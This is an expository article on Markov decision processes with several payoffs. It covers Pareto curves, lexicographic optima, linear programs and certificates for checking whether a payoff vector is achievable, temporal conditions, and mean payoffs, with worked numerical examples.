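# Pareto-optimal and lexicographic strategies in Markov decision processes with several payoffs

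## Decision processes with several payoffs

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the process is in one of a number of states, and a decision maker, either a person or software, picks one of the actions available in that state. The process then moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. These models come from the operations research of the 1950s, and economists, engineers and ecologists now use them too. Computer scientists use them to check systems in which parts fail or messages get lost.

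The classical theory assumes that the decision maker wants to maximise one number, such as profit, but often there are several. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a computer system designer who wants high average performance and low average power consumption. Usually no single strategy is best for every payoff, so the designer has to compare lists of payoffs. Research on such problems began in applied probability, where they are called constrained Markov decision processes.

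### The process and its strategies

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function δ. Every state s has at least one available action. If a is available in s, then δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a takes the process from s to s′. A play is an infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁s₂… of states and actions in which every transition has positive probability. A history is a finite initial part of a play that ends in a state. The decision maker has seen the whole history when choosing the next action.

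A strategy σ (also called a policy, scheduler or adversary) assigns to each history h a probability distribution σ(h) over the actions available in the last state of h. A pure strategy puts probability 1 on a single action after each history. A memoryless strategy assigns the same distribution to all histories that end in the same state. Neither property implies the other, since a memoryless strategy may randomise at every visit to a state and a pure strategy may depend on the whole history.

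Once the start state and the strategy are fixed, only chance remains. The probability that the play begins with the history s₀a₀s₁…sₙ is the product, over the steps t = 0, …, n − 1, of

σ(hₜ)(aₜ) · δ(sₜ, aₜ)(sₜ₊₁), where hₜ = s₀a₀…sₜ.

The decision maker contributes the first factor and the environment contributes the second. These products determine the probabilities of all the events about infinite plays used below.

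The decision maker can also randomise with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. They draw one pure strategy at the start and follow it throughout. By Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn proved for finite games in 1953 and Robert Aumann later extended to infinite ones, for every mixed strategy there is a step-by-step strategy that gives every event the same probability from a given start state, and the converse also holds.

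The product formula shows that every mixed strategy has a step-by-step strategy that gives each history the same probability. For a given mixed strategy, let w(h) be the probability that the pure strategy drawn at the start makes all the choices that occur in h. The mixed strategy then produces h with probability w(h) times the environment's factors. The step-by-step strategy chooses action a after h with probability w(ha)/w(h), where w(ha) is the probability that the drawn strategy makes the choices in h and then picks a. The product of these fractions along h is w(h), so both strategies produce h with the same probability. Conversely, a decision maker with a step-by-step strategy can make all the random choices in advance, one for each possible history. The resulting list of choices is a pure strategy. A play passes through each history at most once, so drawing the actions beforehand gives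 the same probabilities as drawing them on the spot.

The theorem needs perfect recall: the decision maker never forgets earlier observations and actions. Somebody who forgets the first move cannot use separate coin flips to imitate a mixed strategy that plays "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half. Perfect recall holds in a Markov decision process with visible states and actions. The theorem also needs mixed strategies to be allowed to randomise over infinitely many pure strategies with unlimited memory. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, consider a decision maker who flips a coin between two actions in every round. This strategy is memoryless, but it generates infinitely many sequences of actions, so an equivalent mixed strategy must range over infinitely many pure strategies, infinitely many of which need unlimited memory.

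### Payoff functions

A payoff function assigns a number to each infinite play. Four payoff functions appear often in the literature. The last three use a reward r(s, a), positive or negative, for taking action a in state s.

| Payoff function | Value of the play s₀a₀s₁a₁s₂… |
|---|---|
| Reachability of a target set T | 1 if some state sₜ lies in T, otherwise 0 |
| Total reward | lim inf, as n grows, of r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) |
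| Discounted sum, with 0 ≤ λ < 1 | r(s₀, a₀) + λ·r(s₁, a₁) + λ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … |
| Mean payoff | lim inf, as n grows, of (1/n)·[r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)] |

The expected value of a reachability payoff is the probability of reaching the target. The other three payoffs can give very different values for the same play. If the rewards along a play are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the total reward is infinite, the discounted sum with λ = 1/2 is 4/3, and the mean payoff is 1/2.

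The lower limit (lim inf) is needed because running averages may not converge. Suppose a play earns 1 for one step, 0 for the next ten, 1 for the next hundred, and so on. Its average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91, and the lower limit gives it the cautious value, 1/11. To minimise a cost, one changes its sign and maximises.

Reachability, discounted sums and mean payoffs are bounded in a finite process, so their expected values are always finite. The expected total reward, however, can be infinite, and it is undefined if total rewards of plus infinity and minus infinity both occur with positive probability. Results about total rewards therefore come with assumptions that exclude such cases.

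### Payoff sets and two ways to rank vectors

The expected payoff vector of a strategy σ from a start state s is (E[f₁], …, E[f_d]), where f₁, …, f_d are the payoff functions and the expectations are taken under σ from s. The payoff set is the set of these vectors for all strategies. A vector is achievable if some strategy's expected payoff vector equals or exceeds it in every component. The achievable set thus consists of all vectors that are less than or equal to some member of the payoff set in every component.

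In the componentwise order on payoff vectors, u ≤ v if no component of u is larger than the corresponding component of v. Many pairs are incomparable. For example, (0.6, 0) is larger than (0.5, 0.5) in the first component but smaller in the second. The Pareto curve consists of the vectors u in the payoff set for which no other vector v in the set satisfies u ≤ v.

The lexicographic order ranks the payoffs by priority. It compares two vectors at the first component where they differ, so (0.6, 0) ranks above (0.5, 0.5). A strategy is lexicographically optimal if its vector is the largest in the payoff set in this order. This vector always lies on the Pareto curve, because a vector that was at least as large in every component and larger in some would be larger at the first component where the two differ, and so larger in the lexicographic order.

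Definitions of the Pareto curve vary slightly. For example, the set of all numbers below 2 has no largest element, so its curve as defined here is empty. Brázdil and colleagues include limits of payoffs in the curve, which in this example gives the single point 2. They prove that for expected mean payoffs in finite processes, each point of the curve has a strategy that achieves it, so the two definitions agree in that case.

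### An example with three actions

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) illustrates these notions with a small process that has two targets, P₁ and P₂, and three actions in the start state s. Action a₁ leads to P₁ with probability 0.6, and a₂ leads to P₂ with probability 0.8; otherwise, both lead to a dead end. Action a₃ leads to P₁ or P₂ with probability 0.5 each. The process never leaves a target or a dead end, so only the choice in s matters. The payoffs are the probabilities of reaching P₁ and P₂, so the three actions give the vectors (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5).

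A strategy here amounts to three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that add up to 1. Its expected payoff vector is

(0.6p₁ + 0.5p₃, 0.8p₂ + 0.5p₃).

As the probabilities vary, these vectors fill the triangle whose corners are the vectors of the three pure strategies. This filled triangle is the payoff set. The vector (0.1, 0.1) lies outside it because no strategy has both payoffs that low, but it is achievable because a₃ gives more of both.

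The Pareto curve consists of two of the triangle's sides. One runs from (0, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5) along the line y = 0.8 − 0.6x and contains the mixtures of a₂ and a₃. The other runs from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0) along y = 3 − 5x and contains the mixtures of a₃ and a₁. Only the endpoints of the third side, between (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), are on the curve, because a strategy that mixes a₁ and a₂ can do better on both targets by including a₃.

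If P₁ has priority, the lexicographic optimum is (0.6, 0), and only a₁ achieves it, since any weight on another action lowers the probability of reaching P₁. If P₂ has priority, the optimum is (0, 0.8), achieved by a₂. Switching from a₁ to a₃ would lower the probability of reaching P₁ by 0.1 and raise the probability of reaching P₂ by 0.5. When P₁ has priority, a₁ is still preferred, because under the lexicographic order no gain on the other payoff can make up for a loss on the payoff with priority, however small. The point (0.5, 0.5), which has the largest sum, is optimal under neither ranking.

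The expected payoff vector (0.5, 0.5) is an average over many plays and does not show the outcomes of individual plays. Under a₃, every play reaches exactly one of the targets, so the payoff vector of each play is either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

### Why payoff sets are convex

The payoff set in the example is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Payoff sets are convex in general, as long as the expectations are finite. Suppose two strategies σ and τ have expected payoff vectors u and v. Before the process starts, the decision maker can toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, and follow σ after heads and τ after tails. The expected payoff vector is then pu + (1 − p)v, which covers the line segment from v to u as p goes from 0 to 1.

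We still have to check that "toss a coin, then follow σ or τ" is a strategy in the sense defined above, because σ and τ may themselves randomise at every step. By Kuhn's theorem, we can replace σ and τ by mixed strategies, which are random draws of a pure strategy. A coin toss followed by such a draw is again a random draw of a pure strategy, and the theorem converts it back into a step-by-step strategy.

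A commuting problem in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2026) shows that tossing a coin between strategies can meet requirements that no pure strategy meets. The commuter wants a high probability of arriving within 40 units of time and a short journey on average. Cycling to work takes 30 units. Trying the train takes 5 units, and because of a strike the train leaves only one time in four; otherwise the commuter is back home and must choose again. The train ride takes 5 more units. Always trying the train gives an average journey of 25 units but an on-time probability of only about 0.87. Trying it at most twice and then cycling guarantees arrival on time, with an average of about 27.8. No pure strategy has both an on-time probability above 0.9 and an average below 27, but choosing between these two strategies with a fair coin toss gives about 0.93 and 26.4.

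A convex payoff set can have infinitely many corners. Main and Randour describe an example with four states and two discounted sums that have different discount factors. With reachability probabilities and finite total rewards, the payoff set has finitely many corners.

A payoff set is also specific to one start state. With a single payoff this hardly matters, since for the usual payoff functions one strategy can be optimal from all states. But suppose that two states both lead to the state s of the three-action example in one step, and that we pick the vector (0.6, 0) for one and (0, 0.8) for the other. Each vector is attainable from its own start state, but a strategy that considers only the current state and the time must behave the same way in s in both cases, so it cannot achieve both. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, prove that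 this conflict can arise for discounted costs. They also show that the sets of attainable cost vectors at the individual states still satisfy a recursion.

### Three questions

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of query about a process with several payoffs.

An achievability query asks whether a given vector is achievable. In the three-action example, (0.3, 0.6) is achievable because choosing a₃ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4 gives (0.3, 0.62). The vector (0.4, 0.6) is not achievable, because a strategy that reaches P₁ with probability 0.4 can reach P₂ with probability at most 0.56. For many payoff functions, such queries can be answered with linear programs, which maximise a linear function under linear constraints.

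A numerical query asks for the best value of one payoff subject to bounds on the others. The older literature calls this the constrained problem. If the probability of reaching P₂ must be at least 0.25, the best probability for P₁ is 0.55, which an equal mixture of a₁ and a₃ achieves. If the bound on P₂ rises to 0.7, the best value falls to 1/6. Numerical queries arise when engineers verify a large system piece by piece, for example to find how probable a global error can become if one component fails with probability at most 0.02. They reduce to achievability queries, since the answer is the supremum of the values x for which x together with the bounds is achievable, and bisection can approximate it.

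The answer to a Pareto query is the whole curve. This is useful when the decision maker wants to see the possible trade-offs before settling on bounds or priorities. In the example, each increase of 0.01 in the probability for P₁ along the curve lowers the probability for P₂ by 0.006 until the probability for P₁ reaches 0.5, and by 0.05 after that. No single achievability or numerical query would have revealed this change. Because the curve contains infinitely many points, an exact answer has to be a finite description of it, here three corners and the two line segments that join them.

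## Checking whether a payoff vector is achievable

Let b = (b₁, …, b_d) be the vector in an achievability query and s₀ the start state. The usual method checks whether some strategy achieves b by solving a single linear program. It describes each strategy by its visit frequencies, a finite list with one number for each action in each state. These numbers determine the expected payoffs and satisfy a small set of linear equations, so the program covers all strategies, even though there are infinitely many and most depend on the whole history.

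### Discounted sums with one discount factor

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, use this method for payoffs that are discounted sums with a common discount factor λ. The visit frequency x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the strategy uses action a in state s, where a use at step t counts as λᵗ:

x(s, a) = Σₜ λᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

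Using action a in state s at step t adds λᵗ · rᵢ(s, a) to the i-th payoff, so the expected i-th payoff is the sum of rᵢ(s, a) · x(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two strategies with the same frequencies x(s, a) therefore have the same expected payoffs, even if they produce different plays.

Not every list of numbers is the list of some strategy, because the process can only be in a state if it started there or moved there one step earlier. This gives one flow equation for each state s:

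Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + λ · Σ δ(s′, a′)(s) · x(s′, a′).

Here start(s) is 1 for the start state and 0 for all others, and the sum on the right runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. Each use of a′ in s′ leads to s with probability δ(s′, a′)(s), and the factor λ accounts for the visit happening one step later.

The linear program for the vector b has the variables x(s, a) ≥ 0, the flow equations and one payoff constraint for each i:

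Σ rᵢ(s, a) · x(s, a) ≥ bᵢ.

If some strategy achieves b, its frequencies satisfy all of these conditions. Conversely, every solution gives a strategy that achieves b. In state s it picks action a with probability

σ(s)(a) = x(s, a) / x(s), where x(s) = Σₐ x(s, a).

If x(s) is 0, the strategy never visits s and any choice will do there.

For this to work, the frequencies of σ have to be the numbers x(s, a) that we started from. Let P(s′, s) be the probability that σ moves the process from s′ to s in one step. Both the true frequencies of σ and the numbers x(s) solve the system

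x(s) = start(s) + λ · Σ P(s′, s) · x(s′).

This system has only one solution. If D is the difference between two solutions, then D(s) = λ · Σ P(s′, s) · D(s′), so the sum of the absolute values of D is at most λ times itself. Since λ is less than 1, that sum is 0 and the two solutions are equal.

The strategy σ is memoryless, and the argument applies to the frequencies of any strategy. So from a given start state, every strategy has a memoryless counterpart, possibly randomised, with the same discounted payoffs. For example, in a process with one state, two actions a and b, and λ = 1/2, playing a once and then b forever gives the frequencies x(a) = 1 and x(b) = 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Normalising these gives the memoryless strategy that plays a or b with probability 1/2 each at every step, which has the same frequencies.

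The program has one variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each payoff, and its coefficients come directly from the process. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the achievability query can be too. By comparison, a process with n states and two actions in each has 2ⁿ pure memoryless strategies. To answer a numerical query without bisection, one drops the constraint for one payoff and maximises that payoff instead.

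### Reachability

For reachability probabilities, the natural step is to set λ = 1 and count visits without discounting. The difficulty is that the expected number of visits can then be infinite. Etessami and colleagues solve this problem for targets that the process never leaves. Let F be the set of all target states. The program has a variable y(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state s outside F and each action a, and one flow equation for each such state:

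Σₐ y(s, a) = start(s) + Σ δ(s′, a′)(s) · y(s′, a′).

A play enters F at most once, so the probability of reaching a target state f equals the expected number of entries into f. This is Σ δ(s′, a′)(f) · y(s′, a′), summed over the state-action pairs (s′, a′) outside F. For the i-th target set Fᵢ, the payoff constraint requires the sum of these probabilities over the states f in Fᵢ to be at least bᵢ.

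Before writing down the program, one has to remove every state from which no path leads to a target. Transitions into a removed state disappear, so the remaining probabilities of an action may add up to less than 1. The three-action example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Its dead end D leads back to itself forever, and actions a₁ and a₂ lead there with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. The flow equation for D would be

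y(D) = 0.4y₁ + 0.2y₂ + y(D),

where y₁ and y₂ are the frequencies of a₁ and a₂ in the start state. This equation forces y₁ and y₂ to be 0. The program would have no solution for the vector (0.6, 0), although a₁ achieves it. A play that enters D visits it infinitely often, and no finite value of y(D) can express that.

Even after the removal, a strategy can avoid the targets forever, for example by choosing an action that leads back to the same state. This never helps, because after any history from which the strategy would never reach a target, it can switch to one that reaches a target with positive probability without making any payoff worse. A memoryless strategy with a positive chance of reaching a target from every state has finite frequencies, because the probability that the process is still outside F shrinks geometrically with time.

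Normalising the frequencies gives a strategy, as before. If an action returns to the same state with probability 1, its frequency cancels out of the equation and can be any number. When this frequency is positive, the strategy spends extra steps in that state, but it still leaves through the other actions in the right proportions.

Strategies with memory cannot achieve more than memoryless ones. The argument for discounted sums does not apply here, because the frequencies of strategies with memory may be infinite, so Etessami and colleagues use convexity instead. The vectors that memoryless strategies achieve form a convex set, because they are a projection of the solutions of linear constraints. Suppose that a strategy with memory achieved a vector outside this set. Then for some non-negative weights z₁, …, z_d, this vector would have a larger weighted sum than every vector in the set. But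 the weighted sum is a single payoff, a reward on first entering a target state. By the classical theory of processes with one payoff, some pure memoryless strategy maximises it, which is a contradiction. So for reachability, a vector is achievable exactly when the program has a solution, and a randomised memoryless strategy suffices.

### Two vectors in the three-action example

Once the dead end is gone, the start state is the only state outside the targets. The program for the vector (0.3, 0.6) has three variables, one for each action:

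y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1

0.6y₁ + 0.5y₃ ≥ 0.3

0.8y₂ + 0.5y₃ ≥ 0.6

One solution is y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.4 and y₃ = 0.6. The process visits the start state only once, so the frequencies y₂ and y₃ are the probabilities of a₂ and a₃ in the mixture given earlier.

For (0.4, 0.6), the right sides of the inequalities become 0.4 and 0.6, and there is no solution. To prove this, multiply the inequality for P₁ by 3/8 and the one for P₂ by 5/8, and add them:

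0.225y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.5y₃ ≥ 0.525.

The frequencies add up to 1 and no coefficient exceeds 0.5, so the left side is at most 0.5 and the inequality cannot hold. In other words, under the weights (3/8, 5/8) the three actions score 0.225, 0.5 and 0.5, so every mixture scores at most 0.5, but the vector (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.525.

The weights come from the side of the Pareto curve that joins (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). This side lies on the line 0.6x + y = 0.8, and dividing by 1.6 gives the weights 3/8 and 5/8 and the bound 0.5. A single weight vector can prove that a payoff vector is not achievable, but not that it is achievable. For example, (0.55, 0.4) has a weighted sum of about 0.456, which is below the bound, but it is not achievable because a strategy that reaches P₁ with probability 0.55 reaches P₂ with probability at most 0.25.

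### Certificates for both answers

Such a refutation exists for every vector that is not achievable. This follows from Farkas' lemma: a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) applies the lemma to the reachability program.

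Their certificate consists of a weight zᵢ ≥ 0 for each payoff and a number h(s) for each state outside the targets. The weights multiply the payoff constraints and the numbers h(s) multiply the flow equations. Write δ(s, a)(Fᵢ) for the probability that action a leads from s into Fᵢ in one step. The certificate has to satisfy, for every state s outside F and every available action a,

h(s) ≥ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · h(s′) + Σᵢ zᵢ · δ(s, a)(Fᵢ),

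where s′ runs over the states outside F, and in addition

h(s₀) < Σᵢ zᵢbᵢ.

No strategy can obtain a weighted sum of reachability probabilities greater than h(s) from s. The score of a play at each step is the total weight of the targets reached so far plus the value of h at the current state (0 once the play has reached a target or a removed state). The inequalities guarantee that the expected score never rises, whichever action the strategy picks. The score begins at h(s₀), so the weighted sum of the probabilities is at most h(s₀). A strategy that achieved b would have a weighted sum of at least Σᵢ zᵢbᵢ, which is greater than h(s₀), so no strategy achieves b.

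In the three-action example, the certificate against (0.4, 0.6) is z = (3/8, 5/8) and h(s) = 0.5. To check it, the reader confirms that the weighted payoffs of the three actions, 0.225, 0.5 and 0.5, are at most h(s), and that the weighted payoff of the vector, 0.525, is greater. The weights alone would also refute the vector, but the reader would then have to find the best strategy for the weighted sum. With h(s), one comparison for each state-action pair and one for the vector are enough.

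If the vector is achievable, the visit frequencies serve as the certificate, since anyone can insert them into the linear program and check the constraints. Checking a strategy without its frequencies is harder because it requires computing the strategy's reachability probabilities. Baier and colleagues give a simple algorithm that looks for a solution y and, if there is none, looks for z and h. Both searches are linear programs. Certificates are useful because software for checking probabilistic systems has itself contained bugs, and a certificate lets users verify an answer without trusting the software that produced it.

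A proof that (0.4, 0.6) is not achievable is also a proof that every strategy reaches P₁ with probability below 0.4 or P₂ with probability below 0.6. Engineers often need such guarantees, for instance when an unpredictable environment, rather than a designer, makes the choices in the model.

Certificates can also show which part of a large process matters for the answer. Baier and colleagues delete some states and redirect all transitions into them to a dead state. If a strategy achieves b in the smaller process, then b is achievable in the original, because the dead state can only lower the probabilities of reaching targets. They prove that keeping a set of states is enough to achieve b exactly when some solution y is zero outside that set. To find the smallest such set, they add a variable γ(s) for each state that must be 0 or 1, require y(s, a) ≤ M · γ(s) for a large constant M, and minimise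 the sum of the γ(s). This mixed-integer program is harder to solve in general than a linear program, but a person can inspect the resulting small process by hand.

### Total rewards

Visit frequencies also determine expected total rewards, since each use of an action earns its reward once. For a reward function r, the expected total is the sum of r(s, a) · y(s, a), which is linear in the frequencies. *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) combines bounds on several nonnegative rewards in one program.

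Their running example is a machine that has to complete two jobs. The fast mode takes 1 unit of time and 20 units of energy per run and fails with probability 0.1, in which case the job must restart. The slow mode takes 3 units of time and 10 units of energy and never fails. The aim is to minimise the expected time while keeping the expected energy at or below 30 units. Let F and G be the expected numbers of fast and slow runs. Two jobs have to succeed, so the flow equations add up to 0.9F + G = 2. The expected energy 20F + 10G is then 20 + 11F, and the expected time F + 3G is 6 − 1.7F. The energy bound requires F ≤ 10/11, so the shortest expected time is 49/11, or about 4.45 units.

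One optimal solution runs the second job in slow mode and the first job, on average, 10/11 times in fast mode and 2/11 times in slow mode. Normalising these values gives a strategy that starts each attempt at the first job in fast mode with probability 5/6. If the energy bound were 20, both jobs would have to run in slow mode and the time would be 6.

Queries about expected total reward can have misleading answers when the reward can be infinite. Forejt and colleagues give an example in which the process moves from the start state either to s₁, where it earns 1 at every step forever, or to s₂, where it earns nothing. Suppose that the probability of moving to s₂ must be at least 0.999 and that the expected total reward must be at least r. A strategy that moves to s₁ with probability 0.001 has an infinite expected reward, so it satisfies the query for every r, even though it earns nothing with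 probability 0.999. A designer who relied on the answer could overlook an error in the model.

They therefore require the expected value of every reward that has a lower bound or is to be maximised to have a finite supremum over the strategies that meet the probability bounds. One can check this condition with end components, which are sets of states, with some of their actions, in which a strategy can stay forever and visit every state again and again. The supremum is infinite exactly when some strategy meets the probability bounds and has a positive probability of using an action that earns the reward and belongs to an end component. After using that action, the strategy could instead stay in the component and collect the reward forever.

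This check is an achievability query with one strict bound. Etessami and colleagues handle strict bounds by replacing "greater than bᵢ" with "at least bᵢ + ε" and maximising the added variable ε. The answer is yes exactly when the maximum is positive.

If the process passes the check, no strategy that satisfies the query uses these reward-earning actions inside end components, so one can delete them. Each remaining play eventually settles in an end component where it earns nothing more. Forejt and colleagues add a final state and give every such component an action that leads to it, which represents staying in the component forever. The program then requires the process to take one of the added actions with probability 1, which keeps the relevant frequencies finite.

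Engineers can use the same programs to verify a system in parts. Suppose that a separate controller decides how the machine above runs its jobs, and that it requests at most 0.5 slow runs on average. Since 0.9F + G = 2, the expected time is 20/9 + (17/9)G, which is at most 19/6 for any controller that meets this condition. Checking the condition requires only a model of the controller, and checking the bound on the time requires only a model of the machine. Forejt and colleagues tested this approach on a protocol that three processes use to reach a common decision. For one setting, the computer ran out of memory on the complete model, which had about 29.8 million states. The analysis in parts took 642 seconds, with linear programs of about 350,000 variables, and showed that the protocol needs at most 4,533 steps on average in its first four rounds.

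A year later, in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Forejt and colleagues identified linear programming as the main limit on the size of systems one can analyse. They replaced it with value iteration, which computes successive approximations.

### Temporal properties

Many requirements concern the order of events or long-run behaviour, such as "every request by client 1 eventually receives a response". The manual of PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic systems, includes a multi-objective query for the maximum probability of staying forever in one set of states, subject to visiting another set infinitely often with probability at least 0.9. Conditions of this type are called ω-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can decide whether an infinite play satisfies them. ω-regular conditions reduce to reachability in three steps.

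The first step is to form the product of the process with an automaton for each condition. Each automaton has finitely many states and updates its state after every step of the play, so its current state records everything about the past that matters for its condition. For "visit A and later B", the automaton only has to record whether the play has not yet visited A, has visited A but not B since, or has visited A and then B. A state of the product consists of a state of the process and the current state of every automaton. A strategy that is memoryless in the product therefore needs only finite memory in the original process.

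Under any strategy, with probability 1, the states and actions that a play uses infinitely often form an end component of the product. Whether a condition holds depends only on this component. Forejt and colleagues use Rabin automata, for which the test is simple. A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets (L, K), and a play satisfies the condition if, for some pair, it visits L finitely often and K infinitely often. An end component is good for the condition if, for some pair, it contains a state from K and none from L. Once in a good component, a strategy can satisfy the condition with probability 1 by using every action of the component again and again.

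An end component can be good for several conditions at once, so the last step adds a new target state for each set R of conditions. Every state in an end component that is good for all the conditions in R gets a new action leading to this target. Taking this action represents staying in the component forever. The i-th target set consists of the new states whose set R contains condition i. Etessami and colleagues use a similar construction with other automata, and they prove that a vector of probabilities is achievable for the original conditions exactly when it is achievable for these target sets.

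A two-state example shows how a solution of the linear program becomes a strategy. In state p, action a leads back to p, and action b leads to state q, which the process never leaves. The requirement is to visit p infinitely often with probability at least 1/2, and the same for q. The linear program gives a frequency of 1/2 to the new action in p and 1/2 to b. In the original process, the strategy tosses a fair coin on the first visit to p, then plays a forever after heads and b after tails. It has to remember the result, because a memoryless strategy that plays b with positive probability eventually leaves p with probability 1.

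In larger processes, an end component may have several exits, and the strategy must use each one with the probability given by the program. Baier and colleagues show how to compute a memoryless rule for leaving the component with these probabilities by solving a system of linear equations. Their complete strategy decides at random whether to stay or leave when it enters an end component, and it needs only one bit of memory in addition to the automata.

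The same procedure handles upper bounds, because a condition holds with probability at most p exactly when its negation holds with probability at least 1 − p, and the negation of an ω-regular condition is also ω-regular. For fixed conditions, the procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the process. For conditions written in linear temporal logic, the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, as it already does for a single condition.

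More steps in the procedure mean more places for errors. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the certificates to temporal conditions and also certifies the computation of the end components, so that users can check this part independently too. Mean payoffs require a program, introduced by Brázdil and colleagues, with a second set of frequencies for long-run behaviour.

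### Several discount factors

All of these programs assume that one list of visit frequencies determines every payoff, which is false if the payoffs are discounted sums with different factors. An example is again a process with one state and two actions. Action a earns 1 for the first payoff, which has the discount factor 3/4, and action b earns 1 for the second payoff, which has the factor 1/4. A strategy that plays b once and then a forever has a first payoff of 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 3 and a second payoff of 1.

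No memoryless strategy achieves (3, 1). A memoryless strategy that plays a with probability p has payoffs 4p and 4(1 − p)/3, so a first payoff of at least 3 requires p ≥ 3/4, and the second payoff is then at most 1/3. The proof for a single factor fails because the strategy that achieves (3, 1) has two lists of frequencies, one for each factor, and they normalise to different probabilities. With the factor 3/4, the frequencies of a and b are 3 and 1, so a gets probability 3/4. With the factor 1/4, they are 1/3 and 1, so a gets probability 1/4.

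Both lists have to come from the same strategy. A finite linear program cannot express this requirement exactly, because it can only describe a set with finitely many corners, and the payoff set of this process has infinitely many. If both lists were put into one program, each with its own flow equations, the program would have a solution for the vector (4, 4/3). No strategy achieves this vector, since it requires playing a at every step for the first payoff and b at every step for the second.

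A good strategy in this example changes over time, because the later steps matter far more for the payoff with the larger discount factor. *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* treats the sum of several discounted rewards with different factors as a single payoff. Even in finite processes, memoryless strategies can fall short of the best value by a fixed amount. If b earns 2 instead of 1 in the example, playing b once and then a forever gives a sum of 5, while no memoryless strategy gets more than 4. There are still nearly optimal strategies that never randomise, depend only on the current state and the time, and stop depending on the time after a certain step.

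Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak (2013), in *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs*, study achievability in a more general model, where the discount factor may depend on the current state as well as on the payoff. If it depends only on the state, the problem reduces to expected total rewards and they solve it in polynomial time. The reduction replaces a discount factor of 0.9 with a probability of 0.1 that the process ends after the current step, so the expected reward before the end equals the discounted sum. This doesn't work when the factor depends on the payoff, because the process cannot end for one payoff and continue for another.

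For factors that depend only on the payoff, as in the example with a and b, they prove that achievability is decidable. Strategies need both memory and randomisation, but it is enough to consider those that become memoryless after a certain number of steps. For factors that depend on both the state and the payoff, their results cover only processes without chance and strategies that never randomise. If all factors have the form 1/n for a whole number n, finite memory suffices, and an algorithm can decide achievability using storage polynomial in the size of the input. With other factors, a strategy may need infinite memory.

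## Long-run average payoffs

A mean payoff is the average reward per step, and it depends only on a play's long-run behavior. It suits systems that run without a planned end, such as servers and warehouses. The linear programs for discounted sums and reachability need finite visit frequencies, but in the long run a play uses some actions infinitely often, so mean payoffs need a different linear program. Some requirements also need strategies with infinite memory.

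### Two readings of a requirement

Suppose that the mean payoffs f₁, …, f_d should reach a vector b. Brázdil and colleagues distinguish two readings of this requirement. The expectation reading concerns the average over all plays:

E[fᵢ] ≥ bᵢ for every i.

The satisfaction reading concerns single plays, which have to reach b in all components at once with at least a given probability ν:

P(fᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i) ≥ ν.

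If a file server gives a user a connection of 2,000 kB per second with probability 0.2 and 20 kB per second otherwise, the expected speed is 416 kB per second. This is a sensible measure for the administrator, but a user who needs at least 1,500 kB per second cares only about the 0.2 probability of getting the faster connection.

### The two-loop example

A process has two states, s₁ and s₂, and starts in s₁. Staying in s₁ for a step gives the payoff (1, 0), staying in s₂ gives (0, 1), and moving between the states gives (0, 0). The required payoff vector is (0.5, 0.5).

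Under the expectation reading, it is enough to toss a fair coin once at the start, then stay in s₁ forever after heads or move to s₂ and stay there after tails. The strategy has to remember the result, for the same reason as the strategy for the states p and q in the previous section.

This strategy fails under the satisfaction reading because every play has payoffs (1, 0) or (0, 1). To get (0.5, 0.5) on almost every play, a strategy has to alternate between s₁ and s₂, staying longer each time. In round k, for example, it can stay in s₁ for k steps, move, stay in s₂ for k steps and move back. After n rounds, each payoff averages (n + 1)/(2(n + 3)), which is about 0.42 after 10 rounds and 0.499 after 1,000. The average approaches 0.5 because the moves take up a shrinking share of the steps. But the stays must not grow too fast. If each stay lasted twice as long as the one before, the running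 averages would keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and both mean payoffs would be 1/3.

Every finite-memory strategy reaches (0.5, 0.5) with probability 0, while the strategy with growing stays reaches it with probability 1. A finite-memory strategy and the process together form a finite Markov chain, and almost every play settles in a part of the chain where everything recurs with fixed frequencies. If that part contains both states, the moves between them take a fixed share of the steps, so the two payoffs add up to less than 1. If it contains only one state, the payoffs are (1, 0) or (0, 1).

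No memoryless strategy achieves (0.5, 0.5) under either reading. One that never leaves s₁ gets (1, 0), and one that leaves s₁ but never s₂ gets (0, 1). All others keep moving between the states, and the steps spent moving earn nothing. But memoryless strategies can come close, since staying with probability 0.99 in each state gives (0.495, 0.495) on almost every play.

### When memoryless strategies are not even close

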